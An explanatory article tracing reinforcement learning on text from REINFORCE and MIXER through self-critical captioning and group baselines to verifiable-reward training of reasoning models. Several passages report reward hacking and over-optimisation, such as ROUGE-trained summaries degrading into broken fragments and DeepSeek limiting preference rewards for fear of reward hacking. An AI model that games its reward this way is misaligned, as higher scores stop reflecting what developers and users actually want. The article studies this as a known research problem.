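# Reinforcement learning on language outside human-feedback research, and whether it could have led to reasoning models

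## Verifiable-reward training and the parts it is made of

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model generates several answers, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training makes the right ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and code, and it is the central training method for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long, before they answer. Nathan Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on post-training, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first models to use it successfully. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

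Introductions to the subject usually present RLVR as an offshoot of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw language models into chat assistants. Sebastian Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* begins with RLHF as "where it all started". *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes RLVR as the RLHF framework with a different reward function. But Lambert, who co-wrote the report that gave RLVR its name, calls updating a model on whether its answer is correct "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning". These accounts are compatible, since an old idea can come into use through a recent method, but they leave open whether RLVR needed RLHF to come first.

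### From predicting text to choosing actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

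Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token throughout a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but may well follow a question with another question. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same objective to a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so it can only push the model toward text that somebody has supplied.

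Reinforcement learning drops that restriction. The model produces its own text, and the only thing that comes back is a score. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, spelled out how the vocabulary of reinforcement learning fits text generation. The model is the agent, its parameters define a policy (a rule for choosing actions), each action is the choice of the next word, and a reward arrives when the text ends. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

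π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the average reward r(x, y). The reward can be any function, even one that isn't differentiable, because the method only needs the derivative of the model's own probabilities.

In this setting, an episode is one generated text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole response as a single action. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, and the episode ends with a reward. This is equivalent to the word-by-word description because the logarithm of the product above is a sum over tokens, so making an answer more likely means making each of its tokens more likely given the ones before it. Nothing else acts between tokens, unlike in chess, where an opponent moves between a player's turns.

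### One training step on one problem

Lambert's example is the sum of all the prime numbers below 20, which is 77. Suppose a model generates four answers, each with its working. One arrives at 77. The others arrive at 78 by counting 1 as a prime, 75 by leaving out 2, and 58 by leaving out 19.

A verifier, here a few lines of code, extracts the final number from each text and compares it with 77. The model is usually prompted to put the number in a box or another marked place so that the code can find it. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The code doesn't check the working, so a text in which two mistakes cancel out would also get a 1.

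Next, the training software turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than some reference score. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes the reference from the group itself. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for right-or-wrong rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

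The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

To update the model, the software computes how to change the parameters to make each answer more likely, and multiplies that change by the answer's advantage. It averages the results over the group and takes a small step in that direction. A negative advantage reverses the change, so the three wrong answers become less likely. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, which is crude. The answer that omitted 19 may have listed the first seven primes correctly, but the step makes those tokens less likely too. Such errors should largely average out over many samples.

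If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This matters for the history because RLVR needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. Lambert reports in *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training that developers often keep only problems that the model already solves in roughly 20 to 80 percent of its attempts.

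Real runs repeat the step on a large scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. For programming problems, the verifier runs the generated code against test cases. In Lambert's example, a function for the Fibonacci numbers must return 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10.

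### The human-feedback loop beside it

RLHF addresses tasks for which nobody can write such a checker. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed that reinforcement learning had succeeded in domains with a well-specified reward, but that many goals have none. In their experiments, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward.

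Ziegler and colleagues brought this approach to pretrained language models, and Ouyang and colleagues used it to make InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The InstructGPT recipe started with about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. From these rankings OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts which response a person would prefer:

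probability that A beats B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Finally, the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm trained the language model to score highly, with a KL penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, whereas a checker for sums of primes always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

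| | RLHF, as in Ouyang and colleagues | RLVR, as for R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | Base model |
| Prompts | Requests from OpenAI's customers | Problems in mathematics, code and logic |
| Output | A response | Reasoning, then an answer |
| Reward | Reward model trained on human rankings | Answer checker or test cases, plus a reward for format |
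| Reference score | A second network, the critic | The group's average |
| Update rule | PPO | GRPO, a variant of PPO |
| Restraint | KL penalty | KL penalty |

The two methods differ in several rows of the table, but only the difference in reward is necessary. Lambert describes a 2025 project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, that did RLVR with ordinary PPO and no KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO works with either a reward model or a verifier. Bhaskar and colleagues list written-out reasoning as a second distinction, but it doesn't always hold, since they also train models that reason first and are scored by a reward model.

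The reward component makes it less obvious that verifiable-reward training descends from human-feedback training. In at least one human-feedback paper, by Ziegler and colleagues, optimizing a given reward is the simpler case, and human feedback complicates it. They note that they could optimize a reward function directly if one defined the task, but they use a reward model because their tasks depend on human judgment. They also ran the direct version as a control, with a sentiment classifier as the known reward. A reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated judgments did nearly as well.

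Finished products combine the two methods. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the full DeepSeek-R1 model was trained with rule-based rewards alone in one stage, then with preference rewards added in a later stage. The preference rewards were used only in the last 400 of that later stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking, where a model finds text that scores well without being good. Lambert says the clean distinction between RLHF and RLVR is useful for teaching but rare in practice. The origins of RLVR are therefore a narrower subject than the origins of any commercial reasoning model.

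Verifiable-reward training was in use before it had that name, which comes from the report on Tülu 3, a set of openly documented models that the Allen Institute for AI published in November 2024. Lambert recalls that the team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards" but changed the name because a test suite can verify a program without any single correct program to compare it with. The definition has stayed the same since then, and *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) still contrasts training that uses a rule-based or programmatic verifier with preference-based training.

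### The parts, and what counts as independent

Each part of the method has a history of its own, and the histories do not all run through the same laboratories.

- The gradient estimator converts scores into changes of the parameters. Ranzato and colleagues took theirs, REINFORCE, from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams.
- The baseline is the reference score that makes the estimate less noisy.
- The starting model has to get some answers right before training begins. Lambert cites several sources for the view that only models from about 2024 onward were good enough.
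- The verifier may be an answer checker, a test suite or a program that checks formal proofs.
- Search and self-play find good outputs that plain sampling would miss, or supply a stream of new opponents and problems. The simple loop above does without them, but they showed how far training without human examples could go.
- Generated reasoning is the text between question and answer. In the simplest form of RLVR nobody grades its content.
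- Stabilizers, such as PPO's limit on the size of updates and the KL penalty, keep long runs from collapsing. Shared software belongs here too; one current library, OpenRLHF, runs both kinds of training.

"Outside human-feedback research" can mean that the work behind a part used no human preference data, that it did not build on papers or code that did, or that its authors came from another field. The work of Ranzato and colleagues meets all three criteria. They did it at Facebook two years before the paper by Christiano and colleagues, and they rewarded their models with BLEU and ROUGE, which count word sequences shared with a reference text. People wrote the references, but nobody compared the models' outputs.

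Later work is harder to classify as independent of human-feedback research. The R1-Zero run used no preference data, but *DeepSeek-R1* presents its algorithm as a simplification of PPO and cites Ouyang and colleagues for PPO's wide use in language models, so the run is independent in its data but not in its ancestry. Tülu 3's verifiable rewards also needed no human preferences, though one of its authors wrote a textbook on RLHF. PPO itself appeared in 2017 as a general-purpose algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues used A2C and TRPO instead, but its first author, John Schulman, later worked on InstructGPT. It seems fairest to judge authors by what they had done before the work in question, which would make PPO independent.

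Tracing where a paper's methods came from is the test most relevant to what could have happened without RLHF, since a paper can use no preference data and still rely on tools that human-feedback teams built. It is also the easiest test to apply too strictly, because researchers who cite one source for a method might have found a substitute elsewhere.

### The dates and the question

| Year | Event |
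|---|---|
| 1992 | Williams publishes REINFORCE |
| 2015 | Ranzato and colleagues apply it to summarization, translation and image captions |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, trained partly by self-play, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol; self-critical training for captions appears |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues train deep networks on human comparisons; PPO appears; researchers reward a model for database queries that return the right result |
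| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues apply human comparisons to GPT-2 |
| 2022 | STaR trains a model on its own reasoning when the answer is right; InstructGPT and ChatGPT appear |
| 2024 | DeepSeek introduces GRPO; OpenAI previews o1; the Tülu 3 report names RLVR |
| 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 |

By 2018, reinforcement learning for text was already a small field. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers the method of Ranzato and colleagues, a successor that added a critic, and a third approach that rewarded models for writing text that passed as human-written. None of the three methods needed people to compare outputs during training.

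If the line of work from Christiano and colleagues through InstructGPT had never happened, could the other lines of research still have led to RLVR? If so, how much later than 2024 would it have come?

The answer to the first part is probably yes, because computed rewards for generated text came before deep reinforcement learning from human comparisons. But o1 came nine years after the paper by Ranzato and colleagues, so a computed reward and a gradient estimator were not enough. If weak base models explain most of that gap, removing RLHF might have caused little delay. The delay would have been longer if reasoning models depended on engineering by human-feedback teams, or on the money that followed ChatGPT, some of which went into the base models themselves.

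## Policy gradients applied to sentences: translation and summarization

Translation and summarization were natural places to try reinforcement learning on text because both fields already scored systems automatically, by comparing their output with human-written references. Researchers could use those scores to reward a model without asking people to judge its output. The gradient estimator they used, REINFORCE, is also the basis of PPO and GRPO.

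### The REINFORCE gradient

The quantity to maximize is the average reward J. For a prompt x, it is a sum over every possible output y:

J = Σ π(y | x) r(y)

Training needs the gradient ∇J, which lists how J changes with each parameter of the model. The parameters affect the probabilities, but the reward for a given text is a fixed number. So only the probabilities need differentiating:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y | x)

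This sum has far too many terms to compute. Ranzato and colleagues calculate the number of possible sentences as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the sentence length, with about 10,000 words in the vocabulary and 10 to 30 words in a sentence. Sampling from the model can't estimate the sum in this form either, because its terms aren't weighted by how often the model produces each output.

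The log-derivative step supplies the missing weights. The derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, so ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this gives:

∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(y) ∇log π(y | x)

Each term is now weighted by the probability of its output, so the sum is an average over the model's own samples. A program can draw one output, compute ∇log π for it, multiply by the reward, and get an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average. Since log π is a sum of per-token log probabilities, backpropagation can compute its gradient as it does in pretraining.

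The reward enters the gradient only as a multiplier, so the method doesn't need its derivative. The reward can jump from 0 to 1 when a single word changes, and it can come from a program whose internals are hidden from the model. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the extra term, b Σ ∇π, zero.

Suppose a model outputs one token, which is A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. C earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.2, which can serve as the baseline. If the model samples C, the advantage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

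Language models compute a raw score, or logit, for each token and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The derivative of the sampled token's log-probability is 1 − p with respect to its own logit and −p with respect to any other token's logit, where p is the probability of the token whose logit is varied.

| Token | Probability | Derivative when C is the sample | Times the advantage, 0.8 |
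|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.64 |

Each logit changes in proportion to its entry in the last column. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of C rises from 0.200 to about 0.216.

If the model had sampled A instead, the advantage would have been −0.2 and the logits would have moved in proportion to −0.10, +0.06 and +0.04. This update raises the logit of B even though B earns no reward. However, the average update over the three possible samples, weighted by their probabilities, is −0.10, −0.06 and +0.16, which equals the gradient of J. An update from a single sample can move the logits in the wrong direction, and much of the later work on the method tried to reduce this noise.

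Ranzato and colleagues note that the update looks almost the same as in supervised training, where the correct word replaces the sampled word and the multiplier is always 1. A team that could already train a translation model therefore needed to add little to try REINFORCE on it.

### Exposure bias and the mismatched loss

In 2015, researchers usually trained neural translation models to predict each word of a reference translation from the words before it. Ranzato and colleagues had two objections to this.

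One problem was exposure bias. During training, the model always predicts the next word from the preceding words of the reference, but in use it predicts from its own earlier words, which may be wrong. Because it wasn't trained to continue from its own mistakes, errors tend to accumulate along the sentence.

An existing remedy, Data as Demonstrator (DAD), sometimes fed the model its own words during training but kept the reference as the target. Ranzato and colleagues point out that this can teach the model to repeat itself. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has already written "I took a walk", the target for the fifth word is still "walk".

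The other objection was that the training loss differed from the test metric. The usual loss, cross-entropy, penalizes a model for giving the next reference word a low probability. But researchers scored finished translations with BLEU, which combines the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and penalizes output that is too short. They scored summaries with ROUGE, one variant of which, ROUGE-2, is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that appear in the summary. Neither score is differentiable, so neither could be used as an ordinary training loss.

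REINFORCE deals with both problems, since the model trains on sentences it wrote itself and the reward can be the test metric.

### MIXER

Plain REINFORCE never got going from a randomly initialized model, so Ranzato and colleagues started from one trained with cross-entropy and phased in the reward. They called the algorithm Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce (MIXER). For translation from German to English, with sentences cut at 25 words, their best schedule ran as follows:

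1. Train on the reference translations with cross-entropy for 25 passes through the data.
2. For the next five passes, use cross-entropy on all but the last three words of each sentence. The model writes those three words itself, a program computes the BLEU score at the end, and REINFORCE updates the three choices.
3. For another five passes, let the model write the last six words.
4. Keep extending the model's share by three words until it writes the whole sentence and REINFORCE trains every word.

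The algorithm used one sample per sentence. Its baseline came from a linear regression that predicted the reward from the network's internal state.

Ranzato and colleagues tested MIXER on headline generation, translation and image captioning. Their recurrent networks had 128 to 512 hidden units, which was small even for the time. The headline data were about 179,000 opening sentences from news articles, each paired with its headline. The translation data were about 153,000 sentence pairs from TED talk subtitles, and the captioning data were about 80,000 images. The scores below are for greedy generation, in which the model always picks its most likely next word.

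| Task | Metric | Cross-entropy | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER did best on every task, but the BLEU reward may not explain all of the improvement. In translation, DAD achieved about four-fifths of the gain without any sentence-level reward, so most of the improvement there could have come from training on the model's own words. On headlines, DAD did worse than cross-entropy, which is stronger evidence that the reward helped.

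A headline-generation model trained to maximize ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the cross-entropy model, while one trained to maximize BLEU scored 9.32. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that it is important to optimize the metric used at test time. The result looks more worrying in hindsight, because BLEU and ROUGE are both meant to measure quality, and training on ROUGE improved the ROUGE score but lowered the BLEU score.

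### Many candidates, or a critic

A method from older, statistical translation systems reached neural translation at about the same time. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled up to 100 candidate translations of each sentence, added the reference and removed duplicates. They gave each candidate a weight based on its probability P and minimized the weighted average loss, which they called the risk:

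weight(y) = P(y)^α / Σ P(y′)^α

risk = Σ weight(y) × loss(y)

The sums run over the candidates in the set, and the loss is the negative of a sentence-level BLEU score. Shen and colleagues found that α = 0.005 worked best, which makes the weights nearly equal. Differentiating the risk gives:

∇risk = α Σ weight(y) × (loss(y) − risk) × ∇log P(y)

This is close to REINFORCE with several samples. The term in the middle compares each candidate with the average of its set, which serves as a baseline much as the average of a group of answers does in GRPO. Shen and colleagues presented the method as an alternative to reinforcement learning, although the two differ mainly in how they estimate the average.

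Minimum risk training produced large gains over maximum likelihood training, which has the same objective as cross-entropy. Chinese-to-English translation improved by up to 7.20 BLEU points, English-to-French from 29.88 to 31.30, and English-to-German from 16.45 to 18.02. Shen and colleagues suggest that Chinese benefited more because its data had four reference translations per sentence, and because Chinese is further from English than French and German are. The method was still in use in 2023, when *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* analysed automatic metrics by training translation models to optimize them.

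Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, tried to reduce the noise by predicting the score instead of sampling more. They trained a critic, a second network that estimates the final score for each word the model might write next. The model's update at each position is then a sum over the whole vocabulary:

Σ Q(a) ∇π(a | words so far)

Here Q(a) is the critic's estimate of the further reward if the next word is a and the model continues from there. Words the model didn't sample also get an update, and different words in one sentence can get different credit. The critic receives the reference translation as an input, which is harmless because the critic isn't needed after training.

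The drawback is bias, since an inaccurate critic gives a wrong gradient. Bahdanau and colleagues found that the critic could badly overestimate the value of words the model rarely chose, and they had to penalize it for spreading its estimates too widely. They also needed a second, slowly updated copy of the critic to compute its training targets, because training the model and critic together did not work at all without that delay.

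On the TED data, with greedy generation, cross-entropy training scored 19.33 BLEU in their setup, REINFORCE with a simple baseline scored 20.92, and the actor-critic method scored 21.66. The best result, 22.24, came from ordinary REINFORCE with the critic's estimate as its baseline. On a larger English-to-French dataset of more than 12 million examples, the full actor-critic method outscored that version of REINFORCE, 30.85 to 29.83, with both methods combined with the cross-entropy objective.

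Some of these refinements mattered less on stronger models. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) applied REINFORCE to Transformers, the architecture that language models still use, with up to 24 million sentence pairs. A learned baseline changed the score by at most 0.04 BLEU points, and rewarding each word for its contribution to BLEU, instead of rewarding only the finished sentence, changed it by at most 0.05. Random sampling worked better than beam search, which keeps only the most probable candidates. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the samples' greater variety. Mixing in some cross-entropy also helped. Without extra data, their best settings gained 0.46 to 0.75 points over maximum likelihood, far less than the gains on the weak networks of 2015.

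### Higher scores without better text

By 2016 several methods could raise BLEU scores, and researchers could ask whether readers noticed the difference. BLEU and ROUGE measure overlap with a reference, which is a poor substitute for correctness. Suppose the reference is "the committee did not approve the plan". The sentence "the committee did approve the plan" has the opposite meaning, but it contains four of the reference's six word pairs, for a ROUGE-2 recall of 0.67. "The panel rejected the proposal" is a fair paraphrase and scores zero.

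*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes reinforcement learning on a model close to the one behind Google's translation service. Google trained the model on 36 million English–French sentence pairs, first by maximum likelihood for about six days on 96 graphics processors, then for about three more days with a mixture of maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, the reward was a variant called GLEU. It counts the sequences of one to four tokens that the output shares with the reference translation, calculates what share they make up of each text's sequences, and takes the smaller share.

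The second phase raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters compared translations of 500 sentences, scoring each from 0 to 6. The average score was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after, while human translations averaged 4.82.

The Google team offered three possible explanations: the sample was small, a gain of 0.81 BLEU points may be too slight for people to detect, or BLEU may not match what people value. The first two are plausible. Shen and colleagues had two people compare 100 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which system produced them. One preferred minimum risk training in 54 percent of cases and maximum likelihood in 22 percent, and the other's figures were 53 and 25 percent. The BLEU gain there was several times larger than Google's. So optimizing BLEU could produce translations that people preferred,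 at least when the starting model was weak.

Google's results also suggest that reinforcement learning partly taught the model to write translations of the right length, which a simple correction could achieve too. Before any adjustment for length, the model trained by maximum likelihood scored 30.3 BLEU on the development data and the reinforced model scored 32.0. The team then changed the search procedure that picks the final translation, to stop it favouring short outputs and to make it cover the whole source sentence. With the best settings, the scores were 31.4 and 32.2, so more than half of the advantage disappeared. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data, saying it was unsure whether the method improved translations or only BLEU.

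The problem was clearer in summarization, where optimizing the metric made the text worse. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Their reward was a version of ROUGE, and they used self-critical training, a form of REINFORCE that takes its baseline from the model's own greedy output. For each model, five people rated each of 100 summaries on a scale from 1 to 10.

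| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score was the least readable by a wide margin. Its summaries typically had a string of broken sentences near the end. One summary of a report on a Formula 1 race trails off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." before ending in stray words and full stops. It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, against 41.58 for the maximum-likelihood summary of the same article. The fragments barely lowered the score because they contained words that were likely to appear in the reference. When the reward was ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

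Adding the maximum-likelihood objective back in fixed the readability problem and gave the best human ratings of the three. Paulus and colleagues reasoned that this objective is essentially a language model, so it keeps the text natural while the reward improves the metric score. The KL penalty in RLHF does a similar job by keeping the model close to one that already writes well. Summarization researchers were therefore familiar with restraining the policy to protect fluency before anyone applied human comparisons to GPT-2.

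### Learned rewards and checked answers

A restraint limits the damage from a bad reward but doesn't improve the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) tried to improve the reward without human judgments by comparing meanings instead of words. It replaced ROUGE with BERTScore, which uses a pretrained language model to measure how similar a summary is to the reference. The reward still depended on having a good reference.

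At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) removed the reference summary from the reward. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they argued that summary quality is hard to quantify without human judgment, and cited Paulus and colleagues among the evidence against ROUGE. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them and optimized a language model against it with PPO. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61 percent of the time. For a model about ten times as large, trained only by supervised learning, the figure was 43 percent.

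As evidence against ROUGE, they measured how often it agreed with people about which of two summaries was better. For summaries from the supervised models, it agreed about 57 percent of the time. For the better summaries from the model trained with human feedback, it agreed only about 50 percent of the time, the level of chance, while the reward models agreed 62 percent of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward separately from the training algorithm. They generated many summaries of each post and kept whichever one scored highest on a given metric. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the summaries ROUGE picked peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than the quality of those the reward models picked. Because the model was never updated, this weakness came from ROUGE as an objective and not from REINFORCE.

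Learned rewards had the same weakness to a lesser degree. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized hard against an early reward model, people liked the summaries less and less, until the predicted scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The reward models also tended to give longer summaries higher scores. Collecting the data took thousands of hours of labelers' time.

Human-feedback research built on this earlier work. Stiennon and colleagues list the actor-critic paper by Bahdanau and colleagues among the earlier uses of reinforcement learning to optimize automatic metrics, and they present human comparisons as a better reward for an established kind of training. Their argument for switching to human comparisons is much weaker for arithmetic or code.

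A verifier computes its reward automatically, as ROUGE does, but it checks whether an output is correct rather than how closely it matches a reference. If the reference is "the sum is 77", the answer "the sum is 78" shares three of its four words and would earn most of the credit under an overlap metric, but none from an answer checker. The checker also gives full marks to a correct solution that takes an unexpected route, whereas BLEU and ROUGE penalize any departure from the reference wording. Verifiers are imperfect too, since a test suite may miss a bug and an answer checker ignores how readable the working is. But a higher score on a sound checker means that more answers are right, which is usually what the developer wanted, so there is more room to optimize before a higher score stops serving that goal.

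Overlap metrics had a practical advantage in 2015 because they give partial credit. A poor translation with a few correct phrases scores higher than one with none, so even a weak model has something to learn from. A checker that returns only 0 or 1 would have given the small recurrent networks of the time little to learn from on mathematics problems that require several steps, because they would have solved almost none of them.

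## Baselines: from self-critical captioning to group comparison

A reward is most useful when compared with the model's usual reward on the same prompt. A caption that scores 60 may be unusually good for a cluttered photograph but poor for a simple one. REINFORCE makes this comparison by subtracting a baseline from the reward. Much of the work between Williams's 1992 paper and GRPO went into finding a baseline that is accurate and takes little compute.

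### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

As the previous section noted, subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities sum to 1. Written out, the term that the baseline subtracts is:

b Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x) = b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) give this proof in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. Its one condition is that the baseline must not depend on the sampled output, because otherwise b could not move outside the sum. The baseline may depend on the prompt and on the model's current parameters.

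Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged but can make individual estimates much less noisy. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probability 0.5 each, and the better one earns 11 while the other earns 10. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the better token's logit is +0.5 if the model samples that token and −0.5 if it samples the other. Without a baseline, the two estimates are 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and 10 × −0.5 = −5.0. Their average, 0.25, is the true gradient, but each estimate is at least 20 times as large, and one has the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5, the estimates are 0.5 × 0.5 and −0.5 × −0.5, which both equal the true gradient of 0.25.

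In practice, the noise rarely disappears completely, but it shrinks for the same reason. Most of a typical reward is common to all the outputs for a prompt, so that part doesn't indicate which output is better.

The simplest baseline is the average of all past rewards. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces it to Williams and notes that two groups used it successfully for translation in 2017. But this average is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't account for some photographs being harder to caption than others. MIXER's regression and the critic of Bahdanau and colleagues both predicted a separate baseline for each case, which required training a second predictor alongside the model.

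### Self-critical training

Rennie and colleagues, who did the work at IBM, avoided the second predictor by having the model set its own standard. For each image, the model writes one caption by random sampling and another greedily, and the greedy caption's score is the baseline:

update = (r(sample) − r(greedy)) × ∇log π(sample)

If the greedy caption scores 100 and the sampled one 110, training makes every word of the sample more likely. If the sample scores 85, training makes its words less likely. The greedy caption's score is a valid baseline because the greedy caption depends on the image and the parameters but not on the sample. Computing it requires one extra pass through the model, but no critic has to be trained. Users would get the greedy caption, so a sample has a positive advantage only if it scores higher than what the model would currently give them.

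Rennie and colleagues trained on about 113,000 images from the MSCOCO dataset, each with five human-written captions. Their reward was CIDEr, which compares a caption's word sequences with those in the references and gives more weight to distinctive ones. For one of their simpler models, with greedy generation, the scores were:

| Training | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.9 |
| MIXER without its baseline | 101.9 |
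| MIXER | 104.9 |
| Self-critical | 106.3 |

Most of the gain came from optimizing CIDEr, rather than from the choice of baseline. MIXER's learned baseline added 3.0 points, and replacing it with the greedy score added another 1.4. A stronger model that could attend to different parts of the image averaged 110.4 over four runs with no baseline, 113.2 with a learned one and 113.8 with the greedy one. The greedy baseline was slightly better than a learned one, but its larger advantage was that it was simpler.

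A combination of four self-critical models scored 114.7 on the official MSCOCO evaluation server, where the previous best entry had scored 104.9.

Rennie and colleagues also found that dropping MIXER's gradual schedule for phasing in the reward made training faster and gave equal or better results. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, independently found that MIXER was very sensitive to the schedule and gave poor results when used to optimize CIDEr. Their replacement estimated the value of each word by completing the caption several times from that point and averaging the scores, with a learned baseline to reduce the noise. Both groups still began, as MIXER did, with a model trained by cross-entropy.

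Rennie and colleagues also tried giving each word its own baseline, by letting the model finish the caption greedily from that word, but this brought no significant gain. *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports better scores from estimating advantages for short runs of words. The captioning evidence is therefore mixed on whether it helps to assign credit to parts of a caption. A single advantage for the whole text worked well enough to become standard, and GRPO normally uses one too.

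Early in training, most sampled captions score well below the greedy baseline, because a greedy caption is usually better than a random sample. Almost every update then lowers the probability of the sampled caption. In the first pass through the data, the gradient was much noisier than with MIXER's learned baseline, but it became less noisy later.

### Averaging the other samples

An average of several samples is a more direct estimate of what the model usually earns. If the model produces K outputs for one prompt, the baseline for each output can be the average reward of the other K − 1:

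advantage of output i = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (K − 1)

Leaving out the output's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that output, so the gradient estimate is still correct on average. The method needs no critic or greedy pass, and the model also learns from each of the extra samples.

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, tested this idea on the travelling salesman problem. Their network took the coordinates of 20 points and produced a route as a sequence, much as a translation model produces a sentence, and training rewarded short routes. They compared using several samples per problem with using a single sample and a greedy baseline, and concluded that training with several samples reached the same performance with less data. It also saved computation, because the network had to process each problem's coordinates only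 once, however many routes it produced.

Luo (2020) made the same change in captioning a year later. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* kept the self-critical method but replaced its baseline, the score of the greedy caption, with the average score of the other sampled captions. With five samples per image, CIDEr rose on all four model designs he tried, from 104.5 to 105.3 on the weakest and from 126.6 to 129.6 on a Transformer. Over five longer runs of one design, the average gain was only 0.6 points, from 127.3 to 127.9. The gradient was less noisy than with the greedy baseline throughout training.

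The number of samples matters. When Luo used just one other sample as the baseline, CIDEr fell from 122.7 with the greedy baseline to 122.1. A short calculation explains why. If the rewards for a prompt have variance σ², the difference between one reward and the average of K − 1 others has variance:

σ² × (1 + 1 / (K − 1))

With two samples this is 2σ², so the baseline adds as much noise as the reward contains. With five samples it is 1.25σ², and with 64 it is about 1.02σ².

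### The same baselines on large language models

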